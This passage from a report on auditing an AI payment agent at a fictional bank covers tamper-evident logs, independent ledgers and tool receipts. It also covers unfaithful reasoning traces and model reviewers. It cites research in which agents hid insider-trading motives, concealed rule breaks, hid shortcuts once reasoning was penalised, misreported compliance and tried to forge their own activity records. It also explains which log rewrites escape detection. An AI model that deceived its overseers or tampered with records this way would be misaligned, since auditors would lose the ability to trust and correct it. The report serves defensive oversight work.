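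- Whenever its score on the soft rules falls below 1 − *δ*, it recovers within *k* steps.

For the payment agent, the second identifier would be a hard rule and the format of its written reason could be a soft one.

The framework also gives the agent a drift score from 0 to 1. By default, 60 percent of the score reflects broken rules and 40 percent reflects how far the agent's recent mix of actions differs from a reference session. If drift grows at a rate *α* and recovery reduces it at a rate *γ*, the average settles at *α*/*γ*. With a growth rate of 0.02 and a recovery rate of 0.1, it settles at 0.2. This result assumes gradual change, so it does not cover sudden changes such as a vendor replacing the model overnight. The score would also barely move if the agent skipped one check in a thousand alerts.

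Bhardwaj tested the contracts in 1,980 sessions with seven models. Agents under contract complied with 88 to 100 percent of the hard rules. Even if no session had contained a violation, the 95 percent upper bound on the violation rate would have been 0.15 percent, or about 30 violations a day at the bank.

### Is any violation rate acceptable?

Some violations, such as paying a sanctioned company, have no legally acceptable rate, and a single payment can bring a penalty. Supervision rules, such as FINRA's Rule 3110, are less strict, because a violation can occur even when a firm's system is reasonably designed.

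Auditors already accept some failures in controls that people operate. Under the PCAOB's standard on audit sampling, an auditor testing a control sets a tolerable rate of deviation in advance and relies less on the control if deviations exceed that rate. The tolerable rate guides the audit but does not make the deviations lawful. A bank can likewise set a limit on the agent's violation rate, above which it investigates or suspends the agent, while still treating each violation as a breach.

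A bank could also ask whether the agent makes fewer mistakes than its staff. For a fair comparison, it would have to give both the same alerts and grade their work by the same standard. An agent with a lower error rate could still be riskier, because it may make the same mistake on every alert of a certain type, whereas a team of analysts is more likely to make different mistakes.

The limit should also depend on the harm a violation could cause. Kaptein and colleagues say governance should aim to keep the expected cost of violations within acceptable bounds, and *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) holds that a clean test record limits overall risk only when combined with a model of the harm failures cause. Suppose the payment agent skips the comparison on one alert in a thousand, and one flagged supplier in a thousand really is a sanctioned company. If the skips are unrelated to whether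 the supplier is sanctioned, the agent would release about 20 payments a day without the check, but only one every 50 days would go to a sanctioned company. The bank could set a tolerable rate for unchecked payments, but to prevent payments to sanctioned companies it would need a control that blocks any release without the comparison.

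## What to log and what tamper-evident logs prove

To count how often the payment agent skips the comparison, the bank needs to record whether the agent made the comparison for every release. The auditor also needs a reason to trust that record, because the bank is being audited and its own software writes most of the log.

### The record of one payment alert

The table shows a decision record for the 2:14 release, starting with the field the agent controls most and ending with the one it cannot affect.

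| Field | What the bank would keep | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Stated reason | "False match, registration numbers differ" | The agent |
| Retrieved memory | A search that found no notes about the supplier | The memory store, which holds notes the agent wrote |
| Tool calls | The customer lookup, the sanctions search and the release, with every argument | The agent's requests, as the surrounding software logged them |
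| Tool results | Eleven earlier payments; one similar name with a different registration number | The customer database and the sanctions-list service |
| Inputs | The alert, and the versions of the customer record and sanctions list in use | The payment filter and the source systems |
| Configuration | The model version, prompts, settings, tools and policies | The bank's change-control system and the model vendor |
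| Authorization | The agent's permission to release payments of this size | The access-control system |
| Human intervention | None | The case-management system |
| Outside confirmation | A statement showing that $48,000 arrived | The receiving bank |

Ren and colleagues write a similar record for an invented stock order and grade each field as audit evidence. Only the stated reason rests on the agent's own account. They grade a stored belief as an internal record, which ranks above self-report, but they also hold that any record an agent can rewrite is self-report. By that test, the agent's notes are self-report and belong near the top of the table, unless the bank keeps a change history that the agent cannot edit.

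The log needs more than one timestamp for each input. The government may have published the sanctions list at 5 p.m., the bank may have loaded it at midnight, and the agent may have searched it at 2:14 a.m. If the government had added the supplier at 1 a.m., an auditor would need all these times to see that the agent had searched an outdated copy. The log also needs to state why a field has no data, because a blank under "human intervention" could mean that nobody intervened or that the case-management system was down.

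*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes recording the action the model requested separately from the action the software carried out. The two can differ, for example if the software retries a payment release after a timeout and pays the supplier twice. The paper leaves out the model's reasoning text because it varies between vendors, it may be confidential, and vendors may forbid customers to log it. But Ren and colleagues count reasoning among the elements a reviewer needs. The bank should at least keep the agent's one-line reason, since staff will see it in the case file, and label it as the agent's own account.

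No trading-agent study in the review recorded all five of these elements: time-stamped inputs, reasoning, a link from each order to the intent behind it, the model version and configuration, and human intervention. Alpha Arena, a contest in which models traded real money, recorded the first three. *Authority-Inference Separation*, a design that takes authorization away from the model, recorded the order links, the approvals and the policy version. One person classified the studies, often from summaries, so some of these classifications may be wrong.

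### Following a bad input through memory

A complete record of each decision is not enough if an error spreads from one decision to the next. In the earlier example, the agent wrongly cleared a supplier on Monday and relied on its stored note to release another payment on Wednesday. Suppose the mistake came from a wrong registration number in a company registry, and that on Friday the agent used the same note to release a payment to the supplier's subsidiary. When the registry corrects the number, the bank has to find every decision the error affected. Searching the ledger for the supplier's name would miss Friday's payment.

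Ren and colleagues propose connecting records with typed links. A "derived_from" link would connect the note to the registry entry, and a "uses_context" link would connect each release to whatever the agent had read. The bank could then trace the error in three steps:

1. Find every decision that used the wrong registry entry and every note derived from it.
2. Find every decision that used one of those notes.
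3. Find any notes the agent wrote during those decisions, and repeat the second step until nothing new turns up.

This would find the Monday, Wednesday and Friday payments and leave out a Thursday payment to an unrelated company. The list might still include payments the agent would have released without the note, because a link shows only that the note was in the prompt. The bank could check by replaying each decision several times with the note and several times without it.

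Ren and colleagues also mark each link as observed, declared or inferred. The software around the model can observe which notes it put in the prompt. If the bank instead asks the agent which notes it relied on, the answer is only a declaration.

None of the reviewed studies tested whether a reviewer could start from a known fault and find every decision it affected. On the related problem of finding what caused failed runs by teams of agents, the best method tested on one benchmark identified the responsible agent 53.5 percent of the time but the decisive step only 14.2 percent of the time.

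Well-organized records are much easier to use. Mao, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reliable Before Profitable* with QuantHarness, their software for managing agents that write trading strategies. They gave a language model three versions of 44 run records, with the same lookup limit for each.

| Version of the record | Requested evidence found exactly | Successful replays |
|---|---|---|
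| Files organized by stage, with links between them | 100% | 44 of 44 |
| The same files, unorganized | 43.2% | 0 of 44 |
| Final files only | 27.6% | 0 of 44 |

"Replay" here meant rerunning the checks and the backtest, which applies a strategy to past market data, and then reusing the reviewing model's saved verdict without running the model again. The unorganized version contained the same files, so its result of zero reflects how hard it was to find and connect evidence within the lookup limit. An auditor with a few weeks to review 600,000 alerts would face a similar difficulty.

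### What the main logging standard covers

Many firms will build their agent logs on OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does. Its basic unit is the span, which records one operation, such as a model call or tool call. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines standard names for the details of agent operations, so that different monitoring products can read the same log.

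These conventions are still changing. In May, the database company Greptime (2026) noted that they were still in "Development" status and that every recent release had changed them. One release changed how chat history is recorded and renamed the field for the model's provider. A bank that keeps logs for years should therefore store the version of the conventions with each log.

OpenTelemetry's conventions suit engineers better than auditors. Its *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* recommends recording the name of the model that responded and the number of tokens, but recording the text the model received is opt-in. A bank that used only the recommended fields would know how much the agent read at 2:14 but not what it read. TinyFish's *the otel genai spec has an implicit reader* points out that the fields for an agent's name and version identify the software but not who authorized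 it to act. Ren and colleagues add that the conventions have no finance fields, such as one for the date an input applies to.

*TelemetrySuffBench* (Zhu and Pu, 2026) argues more broadly that a log in a standard format may still lack the links needed for a particular diagnosis. The benchmark removes identities, decisions, relations and other signals from agent records and measures which questions a reviewer can still answer. According to Ren and colleagues' summary of the result, logs based on current conventions are much better for detecting a failure than for finding where it began. The bank could still use OpenTelemetry for the basic structure and add its own fields for policy versions, approvals and links.

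### How a hash chain exposes an edit

A hash function turns any piece of data into a short code. The same data always gives the same code, and in practice nobody can find different data that gives it too. In a hash chain, each log entry includes the hash of the entry before it. Kodathala (2026), in *aiAuthZ*, uses this method in a gateway that checks agents' tool calls. The hash of entry *n* is:

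*hₙ* = SHA-256(*hₙ₋₁*, *n*, contents of entry *n*)

SHA-256 is a standard hash function. To verify the log, software recalculates every hash from the first entry onward and reports the first one that does not match.

Suppose the agent released the money on another alert without comparing registration numbers, and an employee later edits the third log entry to add a comparison that never happened. The hashes below are invented and much shorter than real ones.

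| Entry | Original hash | Hash after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Alert arrives | a41f | a41f |
| 2. Customer lookup | 7c09 | 7c09 |
| 3. Sanctions search (edited) | e5b2 | 88c3 |
| 4. Release | 19d6 | 70fa |
| 5. Stated reason | c3e8 | 2b91 |

If the employee changes only the text of entry 3, the entry's contents no longer match its stored hash, e5b2. If the employee also replaces that hash with 88c3, entry 4 still contains e5b2 as the previous hash, so the mismatch moves to entry 4. To remove it, the employee has to recalculate every hash from entry 4 to the end of the log.

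Anyone who can write to the whole log can easily recalculate its hashes. Bindschaedler and colleagues found that recording and chaining an entry typically took about 48 microseconds. At five entries per alert, the bank's log grows by 3 million entries a month, and an employee could rebuild all of them in about two and a half minutes. The new chain would pass verification because every hash in it would be correct.

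The rewrite can be detected if someone the employee doesn't control holds one of the old hashes. Suppose the bank's external auditor received the hash c3e8 at 3 a.m. The rewritten log gives 2b91 for the same entry, so the auditor knows that someone changed that entry or an earlier one. A hash kept elsewhere for this purpose is called an anchor. Entries written after the latest anchor can still be rewritten without detection.

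An anchor also addresses two other weaknesses of a bare chain. Bindschaedler and colleagues edited a log at ten positions, and the chain alone exposed every edit except the one to the last entry, because no later entry contained that entry's hash. They also tested forks, in which someone keeps two versions of a log and could show one to internal audit and the other to a regulator. Each version is consistent by itself, so the chain exposed none of the ten forks, but comparison with an anchor exposed all of them.

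An auditor can check one entry without the entire log. Software can hash a batch of entries in pairs, then hash the results in pairs, until a single hash is left. This structure is called a Merkle tree, and its final hash depends on every entry in the batch. In a batch of 100 entries, the auditor can confirm that an entry belongs to the batch using seven other hashes, without seeing the other 99 entries.

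### Blockchain or simpler storage?

The bank could keep its anchors in several places, and the main difference is whom an outsider has to trust.

| Location of the anchor | What an outsider has to trust |
|---|---|
| Write-once storage, which blocks changes for a set period | Whoever runs the storage |
| A timestamping service, which signs each hash with the time | The service |
| A transparency log, an append-only list that outsiders can check | The log's operator |
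| A public blockchain | That the blockchain stays available and nobody can rewrite it |

The argument for a blockchain is that the parties don't have to agree in advance on whom to trust, and the anchor survives if the bank or its supplier fails. Bindschaedler and colleagues think a blockchain is most useful in disputes between organizations, such as when one firm's agent gives a task to another firm's agent and each firm denies authorizing the result.

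Anchoring the log need not be expensive. At five entries per alert, the bank writes 100,000 entries a day, the same volume Bindschaedler and colleagues used in their cost estimates. Anchoring once every 100 entries would cost about $6,885 a day on Ethereum itself, but $2.30 on a network built on top of it. These figures depend on the fees and the Ether price they assumed.

A bank already has an external auditor and a supervisor, so it rarely needs a system built for parties who have no trusted third party in common. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that a hash chain with write-once storage is enough for internal audit, and that a timestamping service or transparency log may be cheaper and simpler when the parties have agreed on an auditor. They did not test their blockchain against these alternatives. Brömme (2026), in *A Black Box for Agentic Processes*, also proposes a blockchain but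 acknowledges that the other options may give similar protection. If the bank runs an append-only log itself, outsiders still have to trust the bank.

The fictional bank could send its latest hash to its external auditor every hour. An employee could then rewrite at most about 830 alerts without contradicting a hash the auditor already holds. Brömme suggests choosing the timing by risk, so the bank might send a hash immediately after each large release and cover routine lookups with the hourly hash.

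An anchor, wherever the bank keeps it, proves only that a log entry existed in a particular form by a particular time. If the software recorded a sanctions search that never happened, the anchor would reliably date the entry but not show that it was false. If the bank lost the entry, the auditor would have nothing to compare with the hash.

### Integrity is not completeness

A log has integrity if nobody has altered its entries, and it is complete if it contains every relevant event. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that integrity does not establish completeness.

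Suppose the bank claims that every release in November followed the rule on second identifiers. Its log, written by the agent's own software, lists 400,000 releases, all with a comparison. Two histories could have produced this log:

- The agent made 400,000 releases and compared a second identifier each time.
- The agent made 400,001 releases, skipped the comparison on one, and the software failed to log that release.

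The log is identical in both cases, including its hashes, so an auditor who reads only the log must reach the same verdict in both. A verdict that the evidence supports the claim would be wrong in the second case. Signatures, hash chains and anchors cannot reveal the missing release because it was never logged, so the auditor can only call the claim undecidable.

The proof assumes that the bank may leave out actions but never invents them, and that independent records are accurate. Under the same assumptions, disproving the bank's claim is easier than supporting it. One release without a comparison disproves the claim, provided the record that should contain the comparison is complete. To support the claim, the auditor needs evidence that would have revealed any violation, such as the log of a payment system that no release can bypass.

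Zhao also gives a hypothetical example in which an agent's signed log passes verification and lists three emails, but the firm's mail gateway shows four from the same account. The auditor still cannot attribute the fourth to the agent, because a person might have used the account. The payment agent should therefore have an account that nobody else can use.

Zhao supports the distinction with an experiment by Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) in *Hearsay*. They added a hash chain to the log of the coding agent aider, then made the agent's software write false entries as it ran. In 14 runs the software left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs, but a separate ledger that the agent's software could not write to exposed the false record each time.

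The chain was bound to fail this test because the software falsified each entry before hashing it. The experiment demonstrates the limit but does not show how often real logs are incomplete. Dai and colleagues accidentally found better evidence that the problem occurs in practice. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent that they ran without changes, omitted tool calls from its log in 19 of 28 runs in one set. When the model requested several tools at once or gave an invalid argument, the software rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection, leaving a log that looked complete.

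A similar fault at the bank could hide an attempt by the payment agent to release the money without a sanctions check. If the software rejected that request only because of its format, the log might show just the compliant second attempt.

Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the agent's own software. Reading the records carefully does not reliably reveal alterations. When three people read each record and the majority decided, they flagged only 37 percent of altered records, along with 10 percent of unaltered ones.

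### Checking the log against a second record

The ledger in *Hearsay* records what passes between the agent's software and the model, which programs start, and which files change. Dai and colleagues compare the ledger with the agent's log. An item that appears only in the ledger was omitted from the log, while an item that appears only in the log was invented or altered.

In the strictest test, the researchers fixed the comparison rules before the runs began. The method found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. In 15 of those records, it correctly identified calls that SWE-agent itself had dropped. In another test, it found 109 of 115 alterations but wrongly flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records under the exceptions named in advance. After the researchers added more exceptions, it wrongly flagged one. A bank should expect some tuning for each log format.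 The tests used coding tasks of at most seven minutes, so the detection rates may not carry over to payments.

A second record can contain the same false information as the first. In 14 further runs, the researchers had the software change any failed test result to a pass before either the model or the log received it. The part of the ledger that recorded model traffic therefore contained the false result, but the part that recorded how each test program ended exposed all 11 runs that had a failure to hide. If the bank's software changed a sanctions match to "no match" before passing it on, only the sanctions-list service's own log would show the original answer.

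The bank therefore needs a separate source for each kind of event:

| Event | Independent record |
|---|---|
| Release of a payment | The receiving bank's statement |
| Sanctions search | The list service's own log of searches |
| Model call | The vendor's copy of the request and response |
| Human approval | The log of a separate approval system |
| Change to memory | A database log the agent cannot edit |

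Vendors' copies can be useful evidence. Dai and colleagues retrieved the vendor's copies of 708 model calls, and all matched the ledger exactly. A bank that has its vendor delete prompts immediately to protect customers' privacy cannot do this check.

The daily payment reconciliation confirms that money moved as the ledger shows, but it cannot reveal a missing sanctions check. To find missing checks, the bank could use ordinary software to match every release with an earlier search for the same supplier in the list service's log. The search would also have to include the supplier's registration number, because a search by name alone does not show that the agent compared a second identifier.

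The independent records must be out of the agent's reach. Brömme cites an investigation of a 2026 security incident in which AI agents tried to forge, edit or delete records of their own activity. The staff who run the agent should not control all the records either, because the comparison would then show only that their own systems are consistent.

### Receipts for tool calls

An agent may also report a search it never made or misstate what a search found. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) proposes a signed receipt for each tool call. The software around the model runs the tool and creates the receipt, which contains the tool's name, the time, hashes of the input and output, the number of results and key facts from them. It signs the receipt with a secret key that the model cannot access, so the model cannot forge one. Other software compares the agent's statements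 with the receipts.

If the payment agent wrote "no similar names found" and the receipt showed one result, the software would flag the contradiction. Basu tested the method on 1,800 constructed responses, two-thirds of which contained planted errors. The method detected 94.2 percent of references to invented tool calls, 91.3 percent of false claims that a search had found nothing, and 87.6 percent of wrong counts. It took less than 15 milliseconds per response.

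The signature in Basu's published design covers the tool's name, the time and the two hashes, but not the number of results or the extracted facts. Someone could change those fields without invalidating the signature, so a bank should sign the whole receipt. It should also keep the full output, because a hash does not show an auditor what the agent read.

These receipts protect the bank against the model's mistakes, but they give an auditor little protection against false receipts from the bank, because the bank's software holds the signing key. Basu uses a symmetric signature, so anyone who can verify a receipt can also create one. A public-key signature would let the auditor check receipts without being able to forge them, but the bank could still sign a false one. A receipt signed by the sanctions-list service would be stronger evidence, especially if another organization ran the service.

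The software can issue receipts only for calls it carries out itself. If the bank hands part of an investigation to another company's agent, the bank may see only the final answer. Basu instead checks such answers independently, for example by opening every web page the agent cites. This check caught 78.4 percent of invented web addresses.

### Storage, privacy and deletion

Hashes add little to the size of a log. Entries in *Agent Flight Recorder*'s tests were 512 bytes each, so 100,000 a day would need about 51 megabytes. The text an agent reads can take up far more space, because the software sends the earlier conversation again with every model call. Suppose the payment agent has 40 kilobytes of instructions and calls the model four times per alert. Saving the instructions with every call would take 3.2 gigabytes a day. The bank could instead save each version of the instructions once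 and put its hash in the log entries, which would add less than 3 megabytes a day.

Keeping an independent ledger roughly doubles the storage. In one set of runs, Dai and colleagues found that the ledger needed to be 1.08 times the size of the logs it checked. The ledger they actually kept was 2.78 times the size, because two of the agents rewrote their whole log at each step and the researchers saved every version.

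A full record also contains a lot of personal data. A-Team Insight's *The Missing Audit Trail in Agentic Workflows* advises masking, access controls and retention policies for the audit trail itself. The bank should mask the copies that most staff see and leave the original unmasked. If it masked the registration numbers in the original, nobody could later check whether the agent had compared them correctly.

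Privacy law may require the bank to delete a customer's data once the bank no longer has a legal duty to keep the record, but deleting an entry would break the hash chain. One solution is to encrypt the sensitive contents, store them outside the chain and put only their hash in the log entry. The bank can later destroy the encryption key, which makes the contents unreadable and leaves the chain intact. Kodathala's gateway stores the data the same way but deletes the encrypted contents themselves. It then adds an entry recording the deletion, so that an auditor can tell an authorized erasure from a missing file.

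The bank has to design its keys with deletion in mind. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, software calculates a separate key for each entry from a key for the whole batch. The bank can give an auditor the keys to three entries without exposing the rest. But destroying one entry's key doesn't make that entry unreadable while the batch key exists, because the software can calculate the entry's key again. To erase one customer's data, the bank would have to re-encrypt everyone else's entries under a new batch key and then destroy the old one. A random key for each alert would avoid this, but the bank would have 20,000 more keys to manage every day.

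The remaining hash can also reveal information. If an entry held only a customer's name and account number, someone with a customer list could hash each combination and look for a match. The bank can prevent this by adding a long random number to the contents before hashing, then deleting that number along with the key. Bindschaedler and colleagues caution that whether such erasure satisfies European data-protection law depends on the jurisdiction, the retention policy and what the remaining data reveal.

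Erasure also limits later audits. If the bank destroyed the key to the 2:14 record, the chain could still prove that the agent released a payment that night, but nobody could check which registration numbers it had compared. The bank should therefore suspend deletion for any alert under audit, investigation or dispute.

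## Explanations and reviews written by language models

A complete, unaltered log shows what the payment agent did at 2:14 but not why, so an auditor may turn to the agent's own explanation. A bank that cannot read 20,000 cases a day may also have a second model review the agent's work. Language models write both the explanation and the review, and either can be convincing but wrong.

### Why a plausible reason may not be the cause

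Many models generate a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, before they act. The agent may also write a reason in the file afterward, such as "false match, registration numbers differ". If an auditor questions the agent a month later, the model has no memory of the run beyond what the bank stored, so it generates a likely explanation from that record, as any other reader would.

Researchers call an explanation plausible if it convinces a reader, and faithful if it reflects what actually produced the decision. A language model generates text that fits what came before, and after a release, a good reason for releasing fits best. If the agent wrote its usual reason without searching the sanctions list, the execution path would show that it had skipped the search. The log is less help if the agent searched the list and the numbers differed, but it would have released the money anyway because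 of the importer's eleven earlier payments. The stated reason would then describe the numbers correctly without explaining what led the agent to release the money.

Ren and colleagues describe an early simulation in which researchers had GPT-4, a model from 2023, trade stocks under high pressure and gave it inside information. In most runs it used that information, and it usually hid its reason for the trade from its manager. Even the firmest ban on illegal trades did not eliminate them, though it reduced their rate almost to zero. GPT-4 is long out of date, so the simulation is weak evidence of how often current agents would do this. But it shows that an auditor who relied on an agent's report could accept a false reason for an illegal trade.

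### Evidence from newer models

A common test of faithfulness is to plant a hint in a question, such as a suggested answer, and see whether a model that uses the hint mentions it. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) cites work from 2025 in which reasoning models mentioned the hints they used less than 20 percent of the time. In another 2025 study, cited by Ren and colleagues, models classified financial data and explained which inputs had mattered, but their explanations did not match the inputs that drove their answers.

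A trace can also sound responsible while the model departs from its instructions. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) tested whether models stayed faithful to source documents. For sources the study classed as "opposing", 65.1 percent of a Claude Sonnet model's traces contained an argument that the source was misinformation, followed by an unfaithful output. GPT-4o's traces were more often about the document's structure and never mentioned the departure. DeepSeek-V3 was the most faithful of the three, at 81.3 percent.

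Someone who read the Claude traces but not the original instruction could not have known that the model had replaced its task with a different one. An auditor therefore needs to read the trace alongside the bank's policy. A trace that weighs the importer's long payment history may sound prudent, but the policy requires a second identifier regardless of that history.

A model's statements may have little effect on what it does next. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), agents looked for answers in a source that kept returning useless results. When asked separately, every model called those results useless at least 97 percent of the time. Yet Llama-3.1-8B, whose own reports favored answering immediately at 595 points, answered at only 32 of them and kept searching at the rest. Only a rule enforced by the surrounding software made every model stop in line with its own judgments. Llama-3.1-8B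 is a small model, and larger ones may do better. Still, the statement "I must compare the registration numbers" in a trace is not evidence that the agent compared them.

*ReguSim* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether trading agents that sounded compliant also placed compliant orders. Each simulated session starts with $100,000 and lasts ten trading days, with three decisions a day. The agent submits an order, its reasoning and a statement about compliance. Ordinary software then checks the order against the rules and the agent's holdings, without using the reasoning or the statement.

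In one session, the rules barred trades at prices more than 10 percent above or below the previous close. A DeepSeek V4 Pro agent noted that the stock had risen 15.4 percent, "far exceeding the 10% daily band". It then tried to sell 900 shares at that price and stated that this complied with all the rules, but the software rejected the order.

Newer models made similar errors. The software rejected 8.9 percent of GPT-6 Astra's orders, 11.5 percent of Claude Fable's and 18.9 percent of Kimi K3's. Not every rejection shows that an agent ignored a rule, because some orders failed for lack of cash or shares and some checks used details missing from the prompt. Astra's rate is low partly because it placed no orders in about 42 percent of its sessions.

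Even a faithful explanation does not show that an agent behaved acceptably. Lee and Park had nine models set prices in simulated markets with two or three firms, then compared the factors each model cited with those that actually affected its prices. In the three-firm market, GPT-5's explanations matched its behavior more closely than any other model's did, but GPT-5 still kept prices above the competitive level. The most collusive model's explanations openly described an intent to cooperate with competitors, though they misdescribed what drove its prices.

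### What happens when training penalizes written reasoning

A firm can make an agent's reasoning less informative by trying to improve it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts, or ways to score well without doing the task properly, was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Open mentions of shortcuts fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

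Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26 percent over the run, according to a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), so the model did not appear to be taking fewer shortcuts. If those signs track the true number of shortcuts, unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in mentions. The run was small and did not contribute to any production model, so the effect could be larger or smaller elsewhere.

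A bank could make the same mistake with its own agent if reviewers kept finding notes that say "second identifier not checked" and developers fine-tuned the agent until the notes disappeared. The agent may have learned to check the second identifier, or only to stop mentioning that it hadn't. The developers should score the agent on its execution path, not on its written reasoning. Google likewise does not penalize its models for what they write in their reasoning.

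### Reasoning traces as leads

Traces are still worth keeping because they sometimes reveal misconduct that the agent's final answer hides. The forum post *Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?* describes a single case, in which an agent from an official Google tutorial received an unexpected response from a tool. The trace shows the agent identifying a rule and a way to comply, then breaking the rule and discussing how to conceal this. Its answer to the user did not mention the violation, so an auditor who saw only that answer would have missed it.

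*Trilemma* (2026), a study of how agents choose between honesty, confidentiality and completing a task, found traces "still very useful" for understanding and predicting what agents do. But it was often hard to tell from the traces whether an agent believed something or acted intentionally. An auditor's report should therefore say that the trace mentioned a missing check, not that the agent knew about it.

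Some reasoning traces are probably more trustworthy than others. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research finding that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. It also cites work showing that a model may settle on an answer early and keep generating reasoning long afterward. A trace from a difficult investigation into a chain of subsidiaries may therefore reveal more about how the model reached its answer than one from a routine name match.

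Future traces may show less of a model's work. According to a press report relayed in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), OpenAI's Astra uses a technique called recurrent depth, which lets it work outside the usual step-by-step reasoning.

The bank could search all 600,000 of a month's traces for signs of trouble, such as mentions of skipped checks or appeals to urgency. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) reports that as pressure builds, agents' explanations shift from citing rules to justifying exceptions, while remaining just as fluent. Staff could compare the cases this search flags with the logs. The bank should not count the remaining traces as clean when it estimates its violation rate, because a trace may omit a violation.

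### Testing an explanation by changing the facts

An auditor can test a stated reason by changing the supposed cause and running the agent again. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) automated this kind of test. In one example, the model Gemma-3-27B gave the wrong range for a short piece of code that generates random numbers in 26 of 30 runs. The researchers suspected that the names "max" and "min" in the code had misled it. When they changed the names to "a" and "b" and left the arithmetic alone, the model made the error in only 1 of 30 runs.

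In a controlled replay of the 2:14 alert, the auditor could edit the recorded response from the sanctions list so that the registration numbers match. If the agent still released the payment in most of 30 runs, the difference in numbers probably did not drive its decision. The auditor could also restore the original numbers and remove the eleven earlier payments. These tests show what the agent's decisions generally depend on, but they cannot prove what caused its decision that night.

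A complete investigation by Karvonen and colleagues cost about $1 to $2. Investigating every alert at that price would cost the bank $20,000 to $40,000 a day, but it could afford to pay for a few hundred disputed cases. The researchers also tried three tools that read a model's internal activity, but none helped another model predict the results of such tests better than it could from the transcript alone.

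### How well models review other models

Reviewing 20,000 alerts a day by hand, at ten minutes each, would take about 3,300 hours of work, or more than 400 people on eight-hour shifts. A model can read them all for much less money, so firms have a strong incentive to use one.

Luo and colleagues tested models as reviewers with 900 invented trading records covering five kinds of market manipulation. The model saw one marked record with up to four others on each side, and decided whether the marked one was part of a manipulation. Half of them were. The researchers scored the answers with F1, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of flagged records that really were manipulation, and recall is the share of all manipulation that the reviewer flagged:

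F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The researchers ran the test with account names that hinted at each trader's role, and again with neutral names. The fall in the last column includes only records for which a model gave a valid judgment both times, so it can differ slightly from the gap between the scores.

| Reviewer | F1, revealing names | F1, neutral names | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
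| GPT-6 Astra | 68.6% | 60.6% | 8.0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 80.6% | 62.4% | 18.1 |
| Claude Fable | 83.5% | 70.0% | 13.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 81.0% | 70.9% | 10.1 |
| Fixed rules | – | 70.0% | – |
| Logistic regression | – | 89.2% | – |

The transactions were identical in both versions, so the models had been relying partly on the names. Since half the records were cases of manipulation, a reviewer that flagged every record would have scored 66.7 percent, higher than Astra or Flash scored with neutral names.

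Logistic regression, a simple statistical method, did much better than any of the language models, but the researchers trained it on 900 labeled examples and gave the language models none. Missing information may also explain some of the language models' errors. For example, one type of manipulation depended on the end of a trading period, which the records did not show. Even so, a bank with a good collection of past cases should try a simple detector before it pays for a language model.

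The scores would also be a poor guide to performance at a bank where violations are rare. With neutral names, Claude Fable caught about 75 percent of the manipulation and wrongly flagged about 25 percent of the innocent records. Suppose a reviewer with those error rates checked a day's alerts, of which about 20,000 were compliant and 20 broke the rule. It would catch about 15 of the violations and wrongly flag about 5,000 compliant alerts.

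### How an agent's reason can mislead its reviewer

Luo and colleagues also had the four models review 256 orders from the trading simulation, half of which the software had rejected. The table shows how often each model wrongly approved a rejected order.

| Reviewer | Rules, holdings and order | With the trader's reasoning added | With reasoning and an instruction to check | With reasoning and the software's verdict |
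|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.9% | 14.8% | 12.9% | 0.8% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 17.5% | 18.3% | 15.7% | 14.2% |
| Claude Fable | 6.2% | 14.8% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 20.3% | 17.6% | 17.0% | 0.9% |

Adding the trader's reasoning raised Claude Fable's wrong approvals from 8 to 19 out of 128. An explicit instruction to check the order cut them to 2, and the model rejected no valid orders in these three tests. The evidence for either effect is much weaker for the other models. Flash still approved 14.2 percent of the rejected orders when shown that the software had rejected them.

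A bank can reduce this risk by having the reviewer reach a verdict from the records before it sees the agent's reason. The bank should also leave calculations to ordinary software. When the models didn't have the software's verdict, their wrong approvals all involved cash, holdings or limits on total exposure, which a program can check exactly. None involved the daily price band or the ban on reselling shares on the day they were bought.

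Finding where a failed run went wrong is harder than judging a single order. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced the Who&When benchmark, in which a model reviews logs from teams of agents that failed at a task and names the agent responsible and the step where the decisive error occurred. The reviewing model was given the whole log at once, shown one step at a time, or asked to choose repeatedly which half of the log contained the error. The scores mentioned earlier, 53.5 percent for the agent and 14.2 percent for the step, come from this benchmark. They date from May 2025, and current models may do better. A bank should test its own reviewer on failures with known causes before relying on it to investigate incidents.

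### A proposed audit sub-agent

Ren and colleagues propose an "audit sub-agent", a language model that helps auditors but has no control over the evidence. The work would run in three stages:

1. Ordinary deterministic software keeps the decision records, replays decisions and reconciles the agent's books with outside records.
2. The sub-agent reads this evidence but cannot change it. It picks out cases for review, reconstructs timelines and drafts findings. Each finding cites the records it relies on and grades the strength of that evidence.
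3. A person in internal audit, or a supervisor, signs off on the findings.

For the 2:14 alert, the draft might list three steps, each with a citation: the agent searched the sanctions list, found a different registration number and then released the payment. Software could confirm that the cited records exist and are in the right order, but checking that they support the claims that cite them would be harder to automate. Ren and colleagues would therefore direct the person to the records instead of the summary, partly because people tend to defer to machines.

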